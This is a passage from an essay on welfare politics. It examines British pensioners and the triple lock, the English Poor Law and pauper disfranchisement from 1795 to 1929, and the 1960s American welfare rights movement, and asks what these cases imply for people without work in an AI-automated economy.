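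Governments cut only some of the support for people below pension age. Spending on their disability and incapacity benefits rose from 1.2 percent of national income in 2007–08 to 2.1 percent in 2024–25. Since 2020 ministers have again raised most working-age benefits in line with prices, even when inflation was at its highest for decades. Tax changes since 2010 were worth about £2,200 to the average non-pensioner and less than £130 to the average pensioner, according to Resolution Foundation figures in *Benefit and policy decisions since 2010 have favoured older age groups*.

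A tax cut does little for a household with no earnings, however. Workers gained from tax changes and pensioners from benefit changes, while unemployed people gained little from tax changes and lost from benefit changes. The leverage argument would predict this treatment of workers and the unemployed, but not of pensioners.

### The cuts that governments withdrew

In July 2024, a few weeks after Labour won a large majority, Chancellor Rachel Reeves restricted the winter fuel payment, an annual sum that helps pensioners with heating bills, to those on means-tested benefits. About ten million people lost it. Labour did badly in local elections the following May, and many of its politicians blamed the cut. In June 2025, after one winter, the government restored the payment to pensioners with incomes of up to £35,000 a year.

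Disabled people won a concession within weeks of that reversal, mainly through members of parliament (MPs). A government bill would have set a stricter test for Personal Independence Payment, which helps with the extra costs of disability whether or not a person has a job. More than 120 Labour MPs backed an attempt to stop the bill. Ministers first promised to spare existing claimants, then dropped the stricter test during the debate on 1 July 2025. When the bill became law, it still cut the health-related addition to Universal Credit for most new claimants. In exchange, it raised the standard rate faster than prices, and McFadden puts the increase for a single adult aged 25 or over at about £219 in April 2027.

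Parents affected by the two-child limit waited much longer. In July 2024 Labour suspended seven of its MPs for voting to abolish it. Charities and other Labour MPs kept pressing for abolition, and in November 2025 Reeves announced that the limit would end in April 2026, nine years after it began. The benefit cap remains, and McFadden has confirmed that it will not rise in 2027–28. A large family whose benefits already reach the cap therefore gains nothing from the end of the two-child limit.

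Working-age claimants had allies in parliament, who stopped a disability cut before it took effect. The two-child limit suggests that such help can be unreliable when party leaders are willing to punish those who give it.

By September 2026 a different prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned to change the triple lock itself. Self (2026) reported in *Burnham to change pension triple lock from 2030* that the rule will stay until the end of this parliament. From April 2030 the pension will still rise every year by at least 2.5 percent or the growth in prices, but over time it will only keep pace with earnings. The savings will help pay for a National Care Service that frees old people from care charges. Pensioners would keep the increases they have already received, and much of the money saved would go to older people in another form.

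Burnham also promised that pensioners on low incomes would not be "dragged into paying income tax" during this parliament. A full State Pension will exceed £13,000 a year from April 2027, which is above the £12,570 threshold for income tax. The government is therefore giving up tax it could collect from people who do no work, which is hard to explain if it values citizens for the tax they pay.

### Votes

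The simplest explanation is that older people are much more likely to vote than younger ones. Pensioners are also a large group, with over 12 million people due to benefit from a state pension increase in 2026 (Sky News, *Over 12m people to benefit from state pension increase tomorrow*, 2026). In an April 2026 interview, Michael Gove, a former Conservative cabinet minister, called the triple lock "not defensible". Asked why front-line politicians would not abolish it, he answered "because of who votes" (Self, *Conservatives and Reform reiterate support for pensions triple lock*, 2026). The commentator Dunt makes the same point about the elderly in *Burnham speech* (2026): "They'll murder you out there."

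The winter fuel affair is some evidence that politicians judge voters correctly, though they may misjudge them. The government had a large majority and about four years before it had to call a general election, yet it gave way after one bad set of local results. Burnham's plan has so far met less resistance from the public. YouGov's *Britons support changing triple lock to fund care service* found 48 percent in favour and 28 percent against. Survation's *Where will the public land on Andy Burnham's Triple Lock changes* (2026) put Labour at 28.7 percent within hours of the speech, its highest share since December 2024. But a poll taken that evening cannot measure how people will vote years later, and no pensioner has yet lost any money under the plan.

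Pensioners' votes did not guarantee them generous treatment before 2010. Between 1980 and 2010, according to the IFS, governments generally raised the State Pension only in line with prices, and it fell well behind wages. Thirty years ago the typical pensioner's income was 20 percent below the typical younger person's. Pensioners' votes may have come to matter more because the number of pensioners grew and the gap in turnout between old and young widened after the early 1990s. A better pension may also have given older people more reason to vote to protect it, so their high turnout could be partly a result of the policy.

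### Past contributions

Politicians usually defend the triple lock as a reward for past work. Kevin Hollinrake, the Conservative chairman, told the BBC that the party wanted to recognise people who had paid into the system. A full State Pension normally requires 35 years of National Insurance, a tax on earnings, although people can get credits for some periods without work.

The benefit rules do not fit this explanation well. Pensioners with little or no contribution record can claim Pension Credit, a means-tested benefit, and McFadden has raised it by 3.9 percent too. From April 2027 it will guarantee a single pensioner £247.30 a week. Someone with a full contribution record and no other income will get about £250.70, so 35 years of contributions will be worth less than £4 a week to that person.

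A long working life adds very little to the benefits a person can claim below pension age. Britain pays unemployed people a low flat rate, whereas many northern European countries at first pay them a share of their former wages. A single 60-year-old who loses a job after four decades of contributions can expect roughly £100 a week from Universal Credit, plus help with rent. The state guarantees a pensioner more than twice as much, even one who has never had a job.

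Contributions may still matter to voters, who don't need to check each pensioner's record to think of pensioners as people who have paid in. But voters could just as easily have believed that pensioners had earned their pensions in the 1980s, when the pension was falling behind wages. That belief can explain why Britain pays a pension, but not why the pension now rises faster than the earnings of the people who pay for it.

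### Property

Many pensioners own their homes or have private pensions, so they depend less on the government's annual budget than most claimants. The IFS counts private pensions and rising employment among the reasons the typical pensioner's income grew by 15 percent between 2010 and 2023. Pensioners who rent are less secure. Poverty among pensioners has risen by 2.3 percentage points since 2011–12 despite the triple lock, and Curtice and Clegg attribute this partly to the growing number who rent privately.

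Wealth also seems to bring defenders. In summer 2026, Ben Ansell, a political scientist at Oxford, wrote a paper on tax for a think tank. In a small part of it, he suggested that the wealthiest pensioners who were still working should pay slightly more. In *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?* (2026), Ansell describes condemnation from Mel Stride, then shadow chancellor, and from columnists at two national newspapers, and then angry emails and handwritten notes from pensioners. The much larger part of the paper, on how to fund public services if AI erodes the tax base, attracted little interest.

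The people whom Ansell proposed to tax have jobs as well as money, so the episode is weak evidence of whether a government will look after people who have neither. Pension Credit is better evidence, because it goes to pensioners with small incomes and few savings, and governments have protected it too. The IFS notes in *What are the effects of the 'triple lock'* (2025) that better-off pensioners gain more from the triple lock, since they tend to live longer and collect the higher pension for more years. But property cannot be the main reason for a policy that also covers pensioners who own none.

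### Growing old and being liked

Nearly everyone hopes to grow old, but few people in steady work expect to spend years on Universal Credit. A worker of 30 can therefore see a generous pension as a future benefit, much as Leicht suggests that workers see unemployment benefit as a kind of insurance. Many workers also have parents they would have to support if the state did not, so protecting pensions protects the relatives of people who have labour leverage.

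Expecting to grow old gives people a reason to defend pensions, but it has not stopped British governments from raising the pension age. Britain is raising it to 67 between 2026 and 2028 and plans to raise it to 68 in the 2040s, saving money at the expense of people who were not yet pensioners. As with the disability cuts of 2025, ministers found it easier to take money from future claimants than from existing ones.

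Sympathy is harder to measure, but politicians clearly expect the public to feel more of it for the old. The Conservatives launched a petition in September 2026 urging Burnham "to cut welfare, not the triple lock", although the State Pension is by far the largest benefit in the country. Nigel Farage, leader of the right-wing party Reform UK, contrasted the "bloated benefits bill" with "our elderly". The public judges who deserves help partly by whether people seem to blame for their need, and nobody blames an 80-year-old for not having a job.

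Hardship alone does not explain the difference in treatment. The typical pensioner now has about the same income after housing costs as the typical younger person, and pensioners are half as likely as children to be in poverty. Yet the two-child limit reduced support for families with more than two children. If sympathy had depended only on need, governments would have frozen pensions before cutting support for children.

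Votes explain the timing better than the other possible causes, because politicians feared older voters more as those voters became more numerous and younger people voted less. Sympathy for pensioners and the expectation of growing old probably made the policy easy to defend. Farage and Hollinrake could promise pensioners more without persuading everyone else that pensioners deserved it.

### People who once worked, supported by people who still do

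Pensioners are strong evidence against the premise that governments treat claimants badly because claimants have so little labour or tax leverage. Pensioners cannot strike, and although many pay some tax, they could hardly withhold enough to force a government to act. The improvement in their treatment is even stronger evidence than its level, because Britain needed their work no more in 2012 than in 1985, when their pensions were falling behind wages.

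The case of pensioners does not refute the broader claim that governments neglect people who have no leverage of any kind, because pensioners have votes, sympathetic newspapers and working relatives, and every large party competes for their support. The forecast for an automated economy therefore depends on whether people without jobs would still have real elections and vote in them. The right to vote alone did not protect working-age claimants in Britain, who had it throughout the years of cuts.

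British pensioners also differ from a population that has never had jobs because most of them worked for decades, and other people treat them as having earned their support. If AI took most jobs in the 2030s, the first people to lose their work could also point to their past contributions, but their grandchildren could not. Pension Credit partly weakens this contrast, since it supports old people who contributed little. But they are a minority of pensioners, and they may benefit from the reputation of others their age.

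Someone also has to pay for pensions. Britain has 3.3 people aged 16 to 64 for every person aged 65 or over, and Curtice and Clegg expect that ratio to fall to 1.9 by 2075. They already consider the triple lock unaffordable in the long run, because the taxes that fund it grow roughly in line with earnings. A country where almost nobody worked would have to fund pensions from something other than wages, and we cannot tell from Britain's treatment of its pensioners whether the owners of that source would agree to pay.

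## Poor relief and the pauper's vote in England, 1795 to 1929

Because British pensioners can vote, it is hard to tell what else protects them. Hardly any farm labourers in southern England could vote around 1810, yet England spent a larger share of its national income on poor relief than any other country in western Europe. The labourers' employers needed them for the harvest. A century later, unemployed people in east London had votes but no employer who needed them, and they also received unusually generous relief until the national government intervened.

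### Keeping labourers for the harvest

From 1601, every English parish had to tax local property to support people who could not support themselves. For about 150 years most of the money went to old people, orphans and widows with young children. Parishes in the south and east then began to help many more men of working age, and men rose from about a third of recipients there in 1760 to nearly two-thirds in 1820. In 1795 magistrates at Speenhamland in Berkshire adopted a scale that guaranteed each household a minimum weekly income, based on the price of bread and family size, whether or not the head of the household had work.

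George Boyer, an economic historian at Cornell University, argues that farmers used relief to keep their workers through the winter partly at other people's expense. Grain farms needed many workers at harvest and few in the cold months. A farmer had to make sure his workers had enough to live on all year, or they would leave for another farm or a town. He could employ them all year or pay them very well in the busy season, but Boyer explains on the economics website Econlib that it was cheaper to lay them off in winter and let the parish support them.

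Suppose a labourer will stay in the village only if his family receives £30 a year. A farmer who hires him on a yearly contract pays all of it. If the farmer instead pays £20 in the busy months, the parish pays £10 in winter, and farmers contribute 60 percent of the parish's tax, then the labourer costs farmers £26. Shopkeepers, craftsmen and families who farm without hired help pay the other £4.

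Farmers could arrange this because they dominated most rural vestries, the parish meetings that controlled relief. Under laws of 1782 and 1818, people with more property had more votes in these meetings, up to six each.

Boyer's county figures fit his account fairly well.

| County | Relief per person, 1831 (shillings) | Population employed in agriculture, 1821 | Land used for crops, about 1836 |
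|---|---|---|---|
| Sussex | 19.3 | 50% | 44% |
| Essex | 17.2 | 56% | 72% |
| Devon | 9.0 | 41% | 23% |
| Durham | 6.8 | 21% | 55% |
| Lancashire | 4.4 | 11% | 27% |

Devon had many farm workers but low relief spending. Much of its land was pasture, and animals need care all year, so farmers had less reason to lay workers off. Sussex fits this explanation less well, because it spent more on relief than Essex although it used much less of its land for crops. The historian Steven King, whom Boyer cites, instead attributes the regional differences to the attitudes of the poor and of local officials.

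*Poor relief before the Welfare State*, by the economic historian Peter Lindert (1998), compared Britain with the Continent. By his estimates, English relief spending rose from 1 percent of national income around 1750 to 2.7 percent around 1820, then fell to 2 percent in 1831 and 1.1 percent in 1841. Spending on the Continent was much lower between 1795 and 1834, but the difference was small before and after. Lindert also found that richer countries gave the poor a larger share of their income than poorer countries, but that this share did not keep rising as countries grew richer during the nineteenth century. This is a problem for the "deep utopia" view, described by Leicht, that people share more as they become wealthier.

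Boyer's account supports the leverage argument. The labourers could leave, so their employers made sure they were fed. But leverage does not explain why parishes supported the old. Between 1696 and 1750, spending per person rose by 84 percent after inflation, largely because parishes paid more to elderly people, whom farmers did not need for the harvest. But from 1662 parishes could send away newcomers who seemed likely to need relief, and they used this power selectively against single women, older workers and men with large families.

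### The workhouse and "less eligibility"

In 1832 the government appointed a Royal Commission on the Poor Laws. Two political economists, Nassau Senior and Edwin Chadwick, wrote its report. They recognised that farmers were using relief to "throw upon others the payment of a part" of their wage bill. They argued that this harmed farmers too in the long run, because labourers who could count on relief became less skilled and less diligent.

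Their remedy was "less eligibility", a rule that life on relief must be worse than the life of the poorest independent labourer. Able-bodied people and their families would get help only inside a workhouse, which was meant to be so unpleasant that anyone with another way to survive would refuse to enter. Officials would therefore not have to investigate whether an applicant was destitute. Modern work requirements also use the conditions of aid to discourage people from claiming it.

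The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 grouped parishes into unions, each with a board of guardians to run relief, and set up a national commission to supervise the boards. Relief spending per person, adjusted for inflation, fell by 43 percent between 1831 and 1841.

The workhouse itself can explain only part of this fall. Many boards kept paying outdoor relief, which supported people in their own homes, because it cost less than housing them. In 1841 only about 15 percent of recipients were in workhouses. Historians disagree about how far the able-bodied continued to receive outdoor relief, but the threat of the workhouse probably discouraged many people from applying.

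Farmers still needed harvest workers after the 1834 reform. If they needed them as much in 1841 as in 1831 and yet let them go hungry, that would count against the leverage argument. But Boyer notes that the reform also changed the contracts farmers offered, so labourers may have received in wages some of what they lost in relief. The need for labour can explain why somebody supported these men through the winter, but not why taxpayers paid so much of the cost before 1834 and so much less afterwards.

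The reformers drew on economists' arguments. Thomas Malthus wrote that relief discouraged saving and encouraged people to have children they could not support, and David Ricardo wanted to abolish the Poor Laws gradually. But Malthus published his attack in 1798, and spending on relief kept rising for another twenty years. Fear of unrest was a more recent motive. Farm labourers across the south rioted in 1830 and 1831, in the Captain Swing riots, and the government responded with an inquiry that led to harsher relief.

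A change in who held power explains the timing better. Boyer argues that spending fell partly because the 1834 Act reduced the power of the farmers who hired labour. Landowners also had a reason to support reform, because Senior and Chadwick had told them that heavy relief drove down rents, by half or more in many parishes.

*Suffering from Suffrage* (Andersen, Jensen and Rasmussen, 2021) offers a related explanation. It argues that in countries that already had public poor relief, giving more people the vote at first reduced social spending. The Reform Act of 1832 fits this theory. In the towns, a new voter had to occupy property worth at least £10 a year in rent and have paid his local taxes, including any poor rate, the tax that funded relief. Parliament therefore gave the vote to townsmen who paid for relief and did not receive it, two years before it passed the new Poor Law.

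### How relief cost a man his vote

The 1832 Act also barred a man from voting in a town if he had received poor relief during the previous year. Salmon's *Who could vote?* (2026) reports that even a free vaccination could disqualify him. At first the rule made little difference to most labourers, who did not meet the property requirement anyway. It mattered more after parliament gave the vote to many working men in 1867 and 1884. From 1885 a man who had received only medical care kept his vote, but other relief still disqualified men until 1918 (Higginbotham, *Poor Relief Disfranchisement*).

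The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), wanted to go further and deny the vote to anyone who had received parish relief in the previous five years. Yet he otherwise strongly supported a wide franchise, including votes for women, and the same chapter contains one of the best arguments for it. He wrote that rulers have to consider people who can vote, but have little time for anything "they can with impunity disregard".

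Mill argued for excluding people on relief from the vote. He thought that people who pay no taxes but vote on how to spend them have "every motive to be lavish and none to economise". In his view, a man on relief also depends on other people for his survival and takes more than he contributes, and by becoming dependent he "abdicates his claim to equal rights" in managing the money. He could recover his vote by supporting himself again. Mill also proposed a small direct tax on every adult, so that even the poorest workers could vote as taxpayers and notice what public spending cost them.

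Mill's assumption that people could avoid relief if they chose is hard to defend. The historian Lynn Hollen Lees estimated that about 10 percent of the population received relief each year between 1850 and 1870, and as much as 25 percent over any three years. Many recipients were too old, young or ill to work. When the American Civil War cut off cotton supplies soon after Mill's book appeared, cotton workers in Lancashire had to turn to the Poor Law. Mill's five-year rule would have denied them the vote until long after they had returned to work.

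His reasoning about self-interest also applies to people he did not exclude. Before 1834, the farmers who had shifted part of their wage bill onto their neighbours also gained from public money, and they had extra votes on how to spend it. A contractor who sells boots to the army has as much reason to favour lavish spending as a man on relief. Applied consistently, a rule that disqualified people with a financial interest in public spending would leave few voters.

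The strongest objection to Mill's case for denying paupers the vote comes from his own account of why votes matter. If rulers neglect people who cannot vote, the people most dependent on the state have the most to lose from exclusion. Mill answered that paupers were already so miserable that they would hardly feel this "slight addition". But a man on relief could lose more than status if nobody with power had a reason to check whether the workhouse fed him properly.

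Other countries adopted the same rule as they extended the vote. New Hampshire excluded "paupers" in 1792, and seven more American states had followed by 1844, according to Steinfeld's *Property and Suffrage in the Early American Republic*. They usually did so while removing the requirement to own property, so dependence replaced lack of property as the ground for exclusion. By 1900 fourteen states excluded paupers or people living in poorhouses, and all of them still did in 1934.

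Finland gave women the vote on equal terms with men in 1906 but excluded people who regularly received poor relief (Einiö, Wass and colleagues, *Exclusion du droit de vote des bénéficiaires de l’aide sociale en Finlande*, 2018). Sweden introduced what it called universal suffrage in 1921 but left out people in the long-term care of poor relief institutions. Legislators said these people lacked the independence a voter needs. Sundevall, an economic historian at Stockholm University, argues that this reasoning relied on regulations Sweden had already abolished, which had made these people dependent.

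This history gives some reason to doubt that claimants can rely on democracy. Andersen and colleagues found that wider suffrage reduced spending partly because people who took relief lost rights. Poor people who valued their new vote had to stay off relief to keep it.

### Poplar and West Ham

In 1918 parliament gave the vote to men over 21 whatever their income, and stopped disqualifying people who received poor relief. The following year Labour won control of Poplar, a poor borough by the London docks, and of many of London's boards of guardians. According to Tower Hamlets Council's *The Poplar Rates Rebellion 1921*, the new councillors included railway, dock and postal workers. They gave free milk to mothers and babies, and paid the council's female employees the same as men.

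Unemployment rose sharply in 1920 and 1921, and each district had to support much of its own poor. Poplar had many unemployed people and little valuable property to tax. Interwar London's *The Poplar Rates Rebellion (1921)* (2023) recounts that in 1921 its councillors protested by refusing to collect the taxes the borough owed to London-wide bodies, and thirty of them went to prison. The government then agreed to spread the cost of outdoor relief across London from October 1921, according to *Red Poplar*, an account of the borough's poor relief. Claimants' votes had helped elect the councillors, but the councillors forced the change by refusing to hand over money.

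The number of people on relief in Poplar nearly quadrupled, from 7,144 in 1914 to 28,199 in 1924. The national number roughly doubled between 1914 and 1922, so Poplar's rise was unusually steep. The Spectator (1922), a magazine hostile to Labour, complained that many of London's Labour boards had made idleness more profitable than work.

Votes for claimants do not explain the whole difference, because people on relief in neighbouring districts had also gained the vote. A critic of Poplar, quoted in The Spectator (1921), counted 135 people on relief per 1,000 residents there and only 22 in Whitechapel, which he thought was about as poor. Other voters could also outvote claimants. At the guardians' elections of April 1922, Labour lost control of every London board except Poplar and Shoreditch. Claimants benefited most where they had working-class neighbours willing to pay for their relief.

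Opponents soon proposed to take the vote away again. In May 1922 Reginald Blair, a Conservative MP, said that about 14,000 people on outdoor relief in Poplar were voters and would naturally support the guardians who paid them. He also said that nearly two-thirds of the borough's taxable property belonged to ratepayers with practically no vote there. He asked the minister of health, Alfred Mond, to stop people on relief from voting and to give more votes to those who paid. Mond replied that he had no such power (Hansard, 1922). In January 1926 the *Daily Mail* said that the government was preparing a bill to disfranchise people on relief, according to *Poor Law Relief* (1926) in New Zealand's Evening Star.

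The bill that ministers introduced in the summer of 1926 let claimants keep their votes but provided for removing the guardians they had elected. Its immediate target was the board of guardians in West Ham, which lay just outside the London County boundary and so could not use London's common fund. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Boards of Guardians Default Bill*, Neville Chamberlain, the minister of health, said that West Ham was supporting 919 people per 10,000 in May 1926, against 481 in London and 248 in Birmingham. He put the cost of its outdoor relief at about £20 a year for each recipient, compared with an average of under £16 in England and Wales. He also said the board owed the ministry about £2 million and wanted to borrow another £425,000.

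Chamberlain blamed the system of election. People on relief could now vote for the guardians who set it, while companies paid much of the local tax and had no vote. Parties in a general election compete on many subjects, but he said candidates for a board of guardians had only relief to offer, and he called the resulting promises corruption. George Lansbury, a Labour member from Poplar, replied that politicians who promised tariffs to protect industry were doing the same thing. Chamberlain had considered holding a new election in West Ham but rejected the idea because claimants would vote for whoever promised to continue their relief.

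John Wheatley, Labour's minister of health in 1924, answered that the rich had moved out of industrial districts and left the poor to support one another. More than 60 poor law unions had needed permission to borrow, so West Ham's debts were not simply the result of bribing voters. Another Labour member pointed out that Labour was far from a majority on the West Ham board in 1922, when auditors were already calling the board extravagant. Wheatley warned that the bill would prove the Communists right about democracy, which they described as "a toy given to the workers" that their masters would take away once it became inconvenient.

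Parliament passed the bill, and Chamberlain replaced West Ham's elected guardians with one retired and two serving civil servants. Within weeks, newspapers reported that the new guardians would count more of adult children's earnings when deciding what a family needed. The Local Government Act of 1929 abolished the poor law unions and gave their work to counties and large towns, where claimants were a smaller share of the voters and relief was one issue among many.

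Relief continued after the boards disappeared. Adjusted for inflation, spending per head of population was 29 percent higher in 1936 than in 1926, although the share of people on relief had barely risen. Claimants could still vote for parliament, and no government restored the old disqualification. But they could no longer elect the boards, where their votes had counted most, and in 1934 a new national board took over support for unemployed people who had no insurance.

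### If most voters lived on transfers

Poplar is evidence against the claim that governments help people only when they need those people's work. Its unemployed could not bargain by withholding their labour, yet they were better off than similar people in places where the guardians were less willing to help. The vote gave them some of the protection that farm labourers had a century earlier because farmers needed them for the harvest.

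Mill's argument would also apply much more strongly to a population that lived on transfers. He meant to deny the vote to a minority who had fallen below what he called "the normal condition of a human being", which was to live by one's own labour. If machines did most of the work, nearly everyone would depend on transfers, and Mill's rule would leave the vote to owners and the few who still had jobs. His small tax on every adult would not solve the problem, because people would pay it with money the state had given them.

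Mill's rule would not give those who still had jobs a safe majority either. Blair and Chamberlain had already complained that companies in east London paid most of the local tax and had no vote, and an economy that ran largely on AI would give its owners the same grievance nationally. Mill's argument has survived. Liberty Fund (2015), an American foundation that promotes free markets, published an essay that set out his case against voting by people on relief and applied it to "welfare dependency".

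If most voters lived on state payments, they could defeat a bill to disfranchise them more easily than Victorian paupers could. They would find it harder to notice and stop a gradual shift of decisions about their income to unelected officials. In West Ham, claimants who had a vote kept it after 1926, but they could not use it to remove the three men who decided how much relief they received.

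## The American welfare rights movement, 1966 to 1975

American claimants in the 1960s, like those in West Ham, could vote, but few had jobs in which a strike would hurt anyone. Yet for several years they won more money and new legal rights by claiming everything the law allowed, going to court, and crowding into welfare offices and streets.

### Aid to Families with Dependent Children

The main American programme for poor families began in 1935 as Aid to Dependent Children and became Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) in 1962. It gave states federal money to support children who lived with a single mother. Southern members of Congress had insisted that state and local officials decide who received aid and how much. This helped them preserve an economy that relied on low-paid black workers in the South and Latino workers in the Southwest, according to the Center on Budget and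 Policy Priorities' *TANF Policies Reflect Racist Legacy of Cash Assistance*.

Southern employers, unlike English farmers before 1834, benefited from keeping their workers off relief, because a family with no other income had to accept whatever wages it could get. Employers' need for labour therefore did not guarantee decent treatment for people too poor to refuse the work.

States added moral tests. According to First Focus on Children (2022), an advocacy group, they used "suitable home" rules to deny aid to families with a child born to an unmarried mother. Officials also searched homes, sometimes in the middle of the night, for any man who might count as a "substitute" father. A 1963 federal survey of 5,500 families whose aid had ended found that 34 percent of them, and 44 percent of the black families, were still officially in need when their cases were closed.

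Most people on public assistance could not have bargained with an employer. A League of Women Voters leaflet from 1970, filed with the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of Hearing* (1971), listed about 8 million recipients across all programmes. Nearly 4 million were children, nearly 3 million were old, blind or severely disabled, just over 1 million were mothers, and fewer than 200,000 were fathers.

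### A plan to overload the system

The social scientists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward saw leverage in the number of people who had never claimed welfare. In *The Weight of the Poor* (1966), they estimated that for every person on the welfare rolls at least one more qualified. In New York City an average of 325,771 people received aid each month in 1959, but the 1960 census counted 716,000 with incomes low enough to qualify, which implies that about 45 percent were claiming. In a poor district of Detroit, 20 percent of households received aid and researchers judged that another 35 percent needed it. Some of these families did not know about the programme, and others were ashamed or afraid to ask.

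Piven and Cloward wanted activists to go door to door telling people what they could claim, and then to argue their cases and threaten legal action when officials refused. New York was on course to spend over $500 million on cash assistance in 1966. If the rolls grew by only 20 percent, the city would need about $100 million more. People already on the rolls could also demand the special grants they were entitled to for furniture and winter clothes. The city had spent just $40 per person on these grants in 1965.

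Piven and Cloward aimed to make this cost a national political problem. White voters in the big cities would resent the cost, while black voters would expect the city to pay it, and both groups belonged to the Democratic Party's coalition. Mayors had no money to satisfy them, and state legislatures were unlikely to help. Piven and Cloward argued that a Democratic president would have to replace local welfare with a federally funded guaranteed income to hold the coalition together. Piven still described reform this way decades later, telling Democracy Uprising in *Frances Fox Piven on Polarization as a Tool for Social Change* that politicians "especially don't like divisions within their coalition".

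The plan required very little of the people it relied on. A striking worker gives up wages and may lose the job, whereas a mother who claims aid she is entitled to receives money. Her claim also keeps costing the city money every month, while rent strikes in northern cities had tended to collapse once landlords made a few repairs. Piven and Cloward called this "mass influence without mass participation". Even if no new law followed, poor people would at least have collected what the government owed them.

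In Phenomenal World's *The Weight of Movements* (2020), Piven compared sit-ins and mass claims to a strike by people without steady jobs. The comparison holds in one respect, since officials depended on the poor's cooperation. Welfare offices could stay within their budgets only if many eligible people did not claim benefits, and those people could start claiming. But a government short of money can also cut payments or make claiming harder. Piven and Cloward expected some offices to demand more proof of eligibility, and they counted on federal officials to prevent it.

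Local groups of claimants joined in 1966 to form what became the National Welfare Rights Organization (NWRO), with George Wiley, a chemist and civil rights activist, as its director. By the end of the decade it had more than 20,000 dues-paying members, roughly 2 percent of the mothers on public assistance, in 540 groups. Piven helped to found it but came to think that its organisers had put too much effort into building a formal organisation. In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), she and Cloward argued that poor people win by mass defiance during brief periods of unrest, when politicians are unsure of their support. Leaders who spend those periods recruiting members miss the opportunity, they argued, and their organisations tend to restrain the protests that had frightened officials.

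### Nevada cuts off its claimants

In November 1970 Nevada was supporting 15,905 people through this programme, about three-quarters of them children. It paid $1.07 a day for a child living at home. A witness from the League of Women Voters pointed out to legislators that this was less than half the $2.25 it cost to board a dog in the state capital.

That winter George Miller, Nevada's welfare director, had his staff review every case. They sent recipients' names to the state employment department and received a print-out of earnings and benefits to compare with what each person had reported. Australian officials did much the same on a larger scale 45 years later. By February 1971 Miller's staff had ended nearly 800 of the 4,438 cases and reduced payments in nearly 1,200 more. Recipients had seven days to respond to a notice. Only about 115 requested a hearing, and Miller told the legislature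 he assumed that most of the others knew they were ineligible.

The claimants' lawyers attributed their clients' silence to inadequate notice. Hickey (1971), in the *Las Vegas Review-Journal*, reported the lawyers' complaint that more than 1,040 households had lost their aid without proper warning. Some notices had come too late or gave no reason, and others did not mention the right to a hearing. In October 1970, in a suit brought by Johnnie B. Woods, a mother of six, federal judge Roger Foley had ordered the state to hold a fair hearing before it reduced or ended anyone's aid. On 16 February 1971 he withdrew the order for everyone except Woods, because nobody had formally asked him to treat her suit as a class action. Unless it became one, each family would have to sue separately, which none could afford.

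Protesters filled the welfare offices in Las Vegas and Reno that same day. Wiley promised to take the protests to the Strip, the road with Las Vegas's grandest casinos, according to *Threaten To Block Gambling* (1971) in the *Las Vegas Sun*. Ruby Duncan, a single mother of seven who led the local welfare rights group, had already seen that the Strip was a valuable target because gambling paid for many of the state's public services. The historian Annelise Orleck, in *Public Seminar* (2021), quotes Duncan calling the Strip "the main vein".

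On Saturday 6 March the marchers walked down the Strip to Caesars Palace with the actress Jane Fonda and Ralph Abernathy, who had succeeded Martin Luther King as head of his civil rights organisation. Banning, a writer on Nevada's gambling history, puts their number at about 900, while Orleck's *The Welfare Rights Movement Wanted Society to Value the Work of Child-Rearing* (2023) refers to thousands. They paraded through the casino singing and waving signs such as "Nevada Starves Children", and the management closed the gaming tables. Police made no arrests, and a local student newspaper, The Yell (1971), congratulated them on their restraint. A week later the protesters entered another casino, the Sands, and police arrested 86 people, according to KNPR's *Remembering Ruby Duncan*.

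Foley soon ordered Nevada to restore the benefits, though the state was slow to obey. In April the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare published its own study of the review. The *Las Vegas Voice*, the city's black newspaper, printed the findings as *HEWs Study And Miller's Report Differ* (1971). Miller had said that 22 percent of cases were ineligible. The federal team put the figure at 7.4 percent, and routine checks were already removing almost half of those from the rolls. The special review had uncovered ineligible families in only 3.8 percent of cases. The welfare department was wholly or partly to blame for a third of the errors it had attributed to recipients. John Costa, the federal official in charge, nevertheless thought the review useful because routine checks would have missed the 3.8 percent.

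### What the marches added

The lawsuit and the federal study both began before anyone marched on the Strip. Foley had first ruled for Woods in October, and Duncan wrote that her organisation had asked on 18 December for a federal investigation. A year earlier, in November 1969, the federal government had announced hearings on Nevada's welfare laws that could have cost the state its federal funding, as J. Skelly Wright, a federal appeals judge, noted in a related case. The protesters closed a few gaming tables, but this did not strengthen the claimants' legal argument, which was already strong. Governor Mike O'Callaghan refused the protesters' demands to dismiss Miller and reverse the cuts.

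Publicity may have helped claimants in other states. According to Orleck, Miller had volunteered to test mass cut-offs in a small state after a meeting called by Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. If the cut-offs in Nevada had succeeded without publicity, larger states might have copied them. But Orleck names no state that gave up such a plan because of the protests.

The women also had closer ties to the labour market than most AFDC recipients. Many had come to Las Vegas to work in the hotels, which needed them for part of the year. The hotels laid them off in slow seasons and relied on public assistance to keep them in town, much as English farmers had relied on the parish. But the women won attention by walking in among the customers and closing the gambling tables rather than by refusing to clean rooms, because many of them were laid off at the time.

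Few claimants lived within walking distance of a business like Caesars Palace, which lost money every minute it was closed and whose taxes supported the state. Mothers in rural Alabama, for example, had no such business to occupy. Unemployed people in Argentina later blocked main roads, a more widely available target. The arrests at the Sands also suggest that disruption becomes riskier when people repeat it. By 19 March, eleven more protesters had gone to jail, according to *11 Vegas Welfare Protesters Jailed* (Mosier, 1971). Duvenaud expects a similar clampdown on a much larger scale.

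The longest-lasting gains in Las Vegas came from the kind of organisation that Piven and Cloward distrusted. In 1972 Duncan and her allies founded Operation Life, which turned an abandoned hotel into a health centre and hired poor mothers to deliver social services. They also lobbied and sued to bring federal food stamps to Nevada. Orleck writes that mothers in 17 states obtained money for food and children's health in similar ways, with help from the national movement. When Reagan became president, his officials pushed many of these women out of the programmes they ran, but the programmes survived because so many people depended on them.

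### What the Supreme Court granted and refused

Foley could rule against Nevada because the Supreme Court had recently changed the law on welfare. *Welfare Law in California* (Sitkin, 1970) grouped the period's lawsuits by whether they concerned eligibility, fair procedure or the level of payment. Claimants won the leading cases on eligibility and procedure but lost the one on payment levels.

In *King v. Smith* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down an Alabama rule that denied aid to children whose mother had a sexual relationship with a man, whether or not he supported them. It held that under federal law a "parent" meant someone with a legal duty to support the child. In *Shapiro v. Thompson* (1969), it stopped states from making newcomers wait a year for aid, because the rule penalised people for using their right to move between states.

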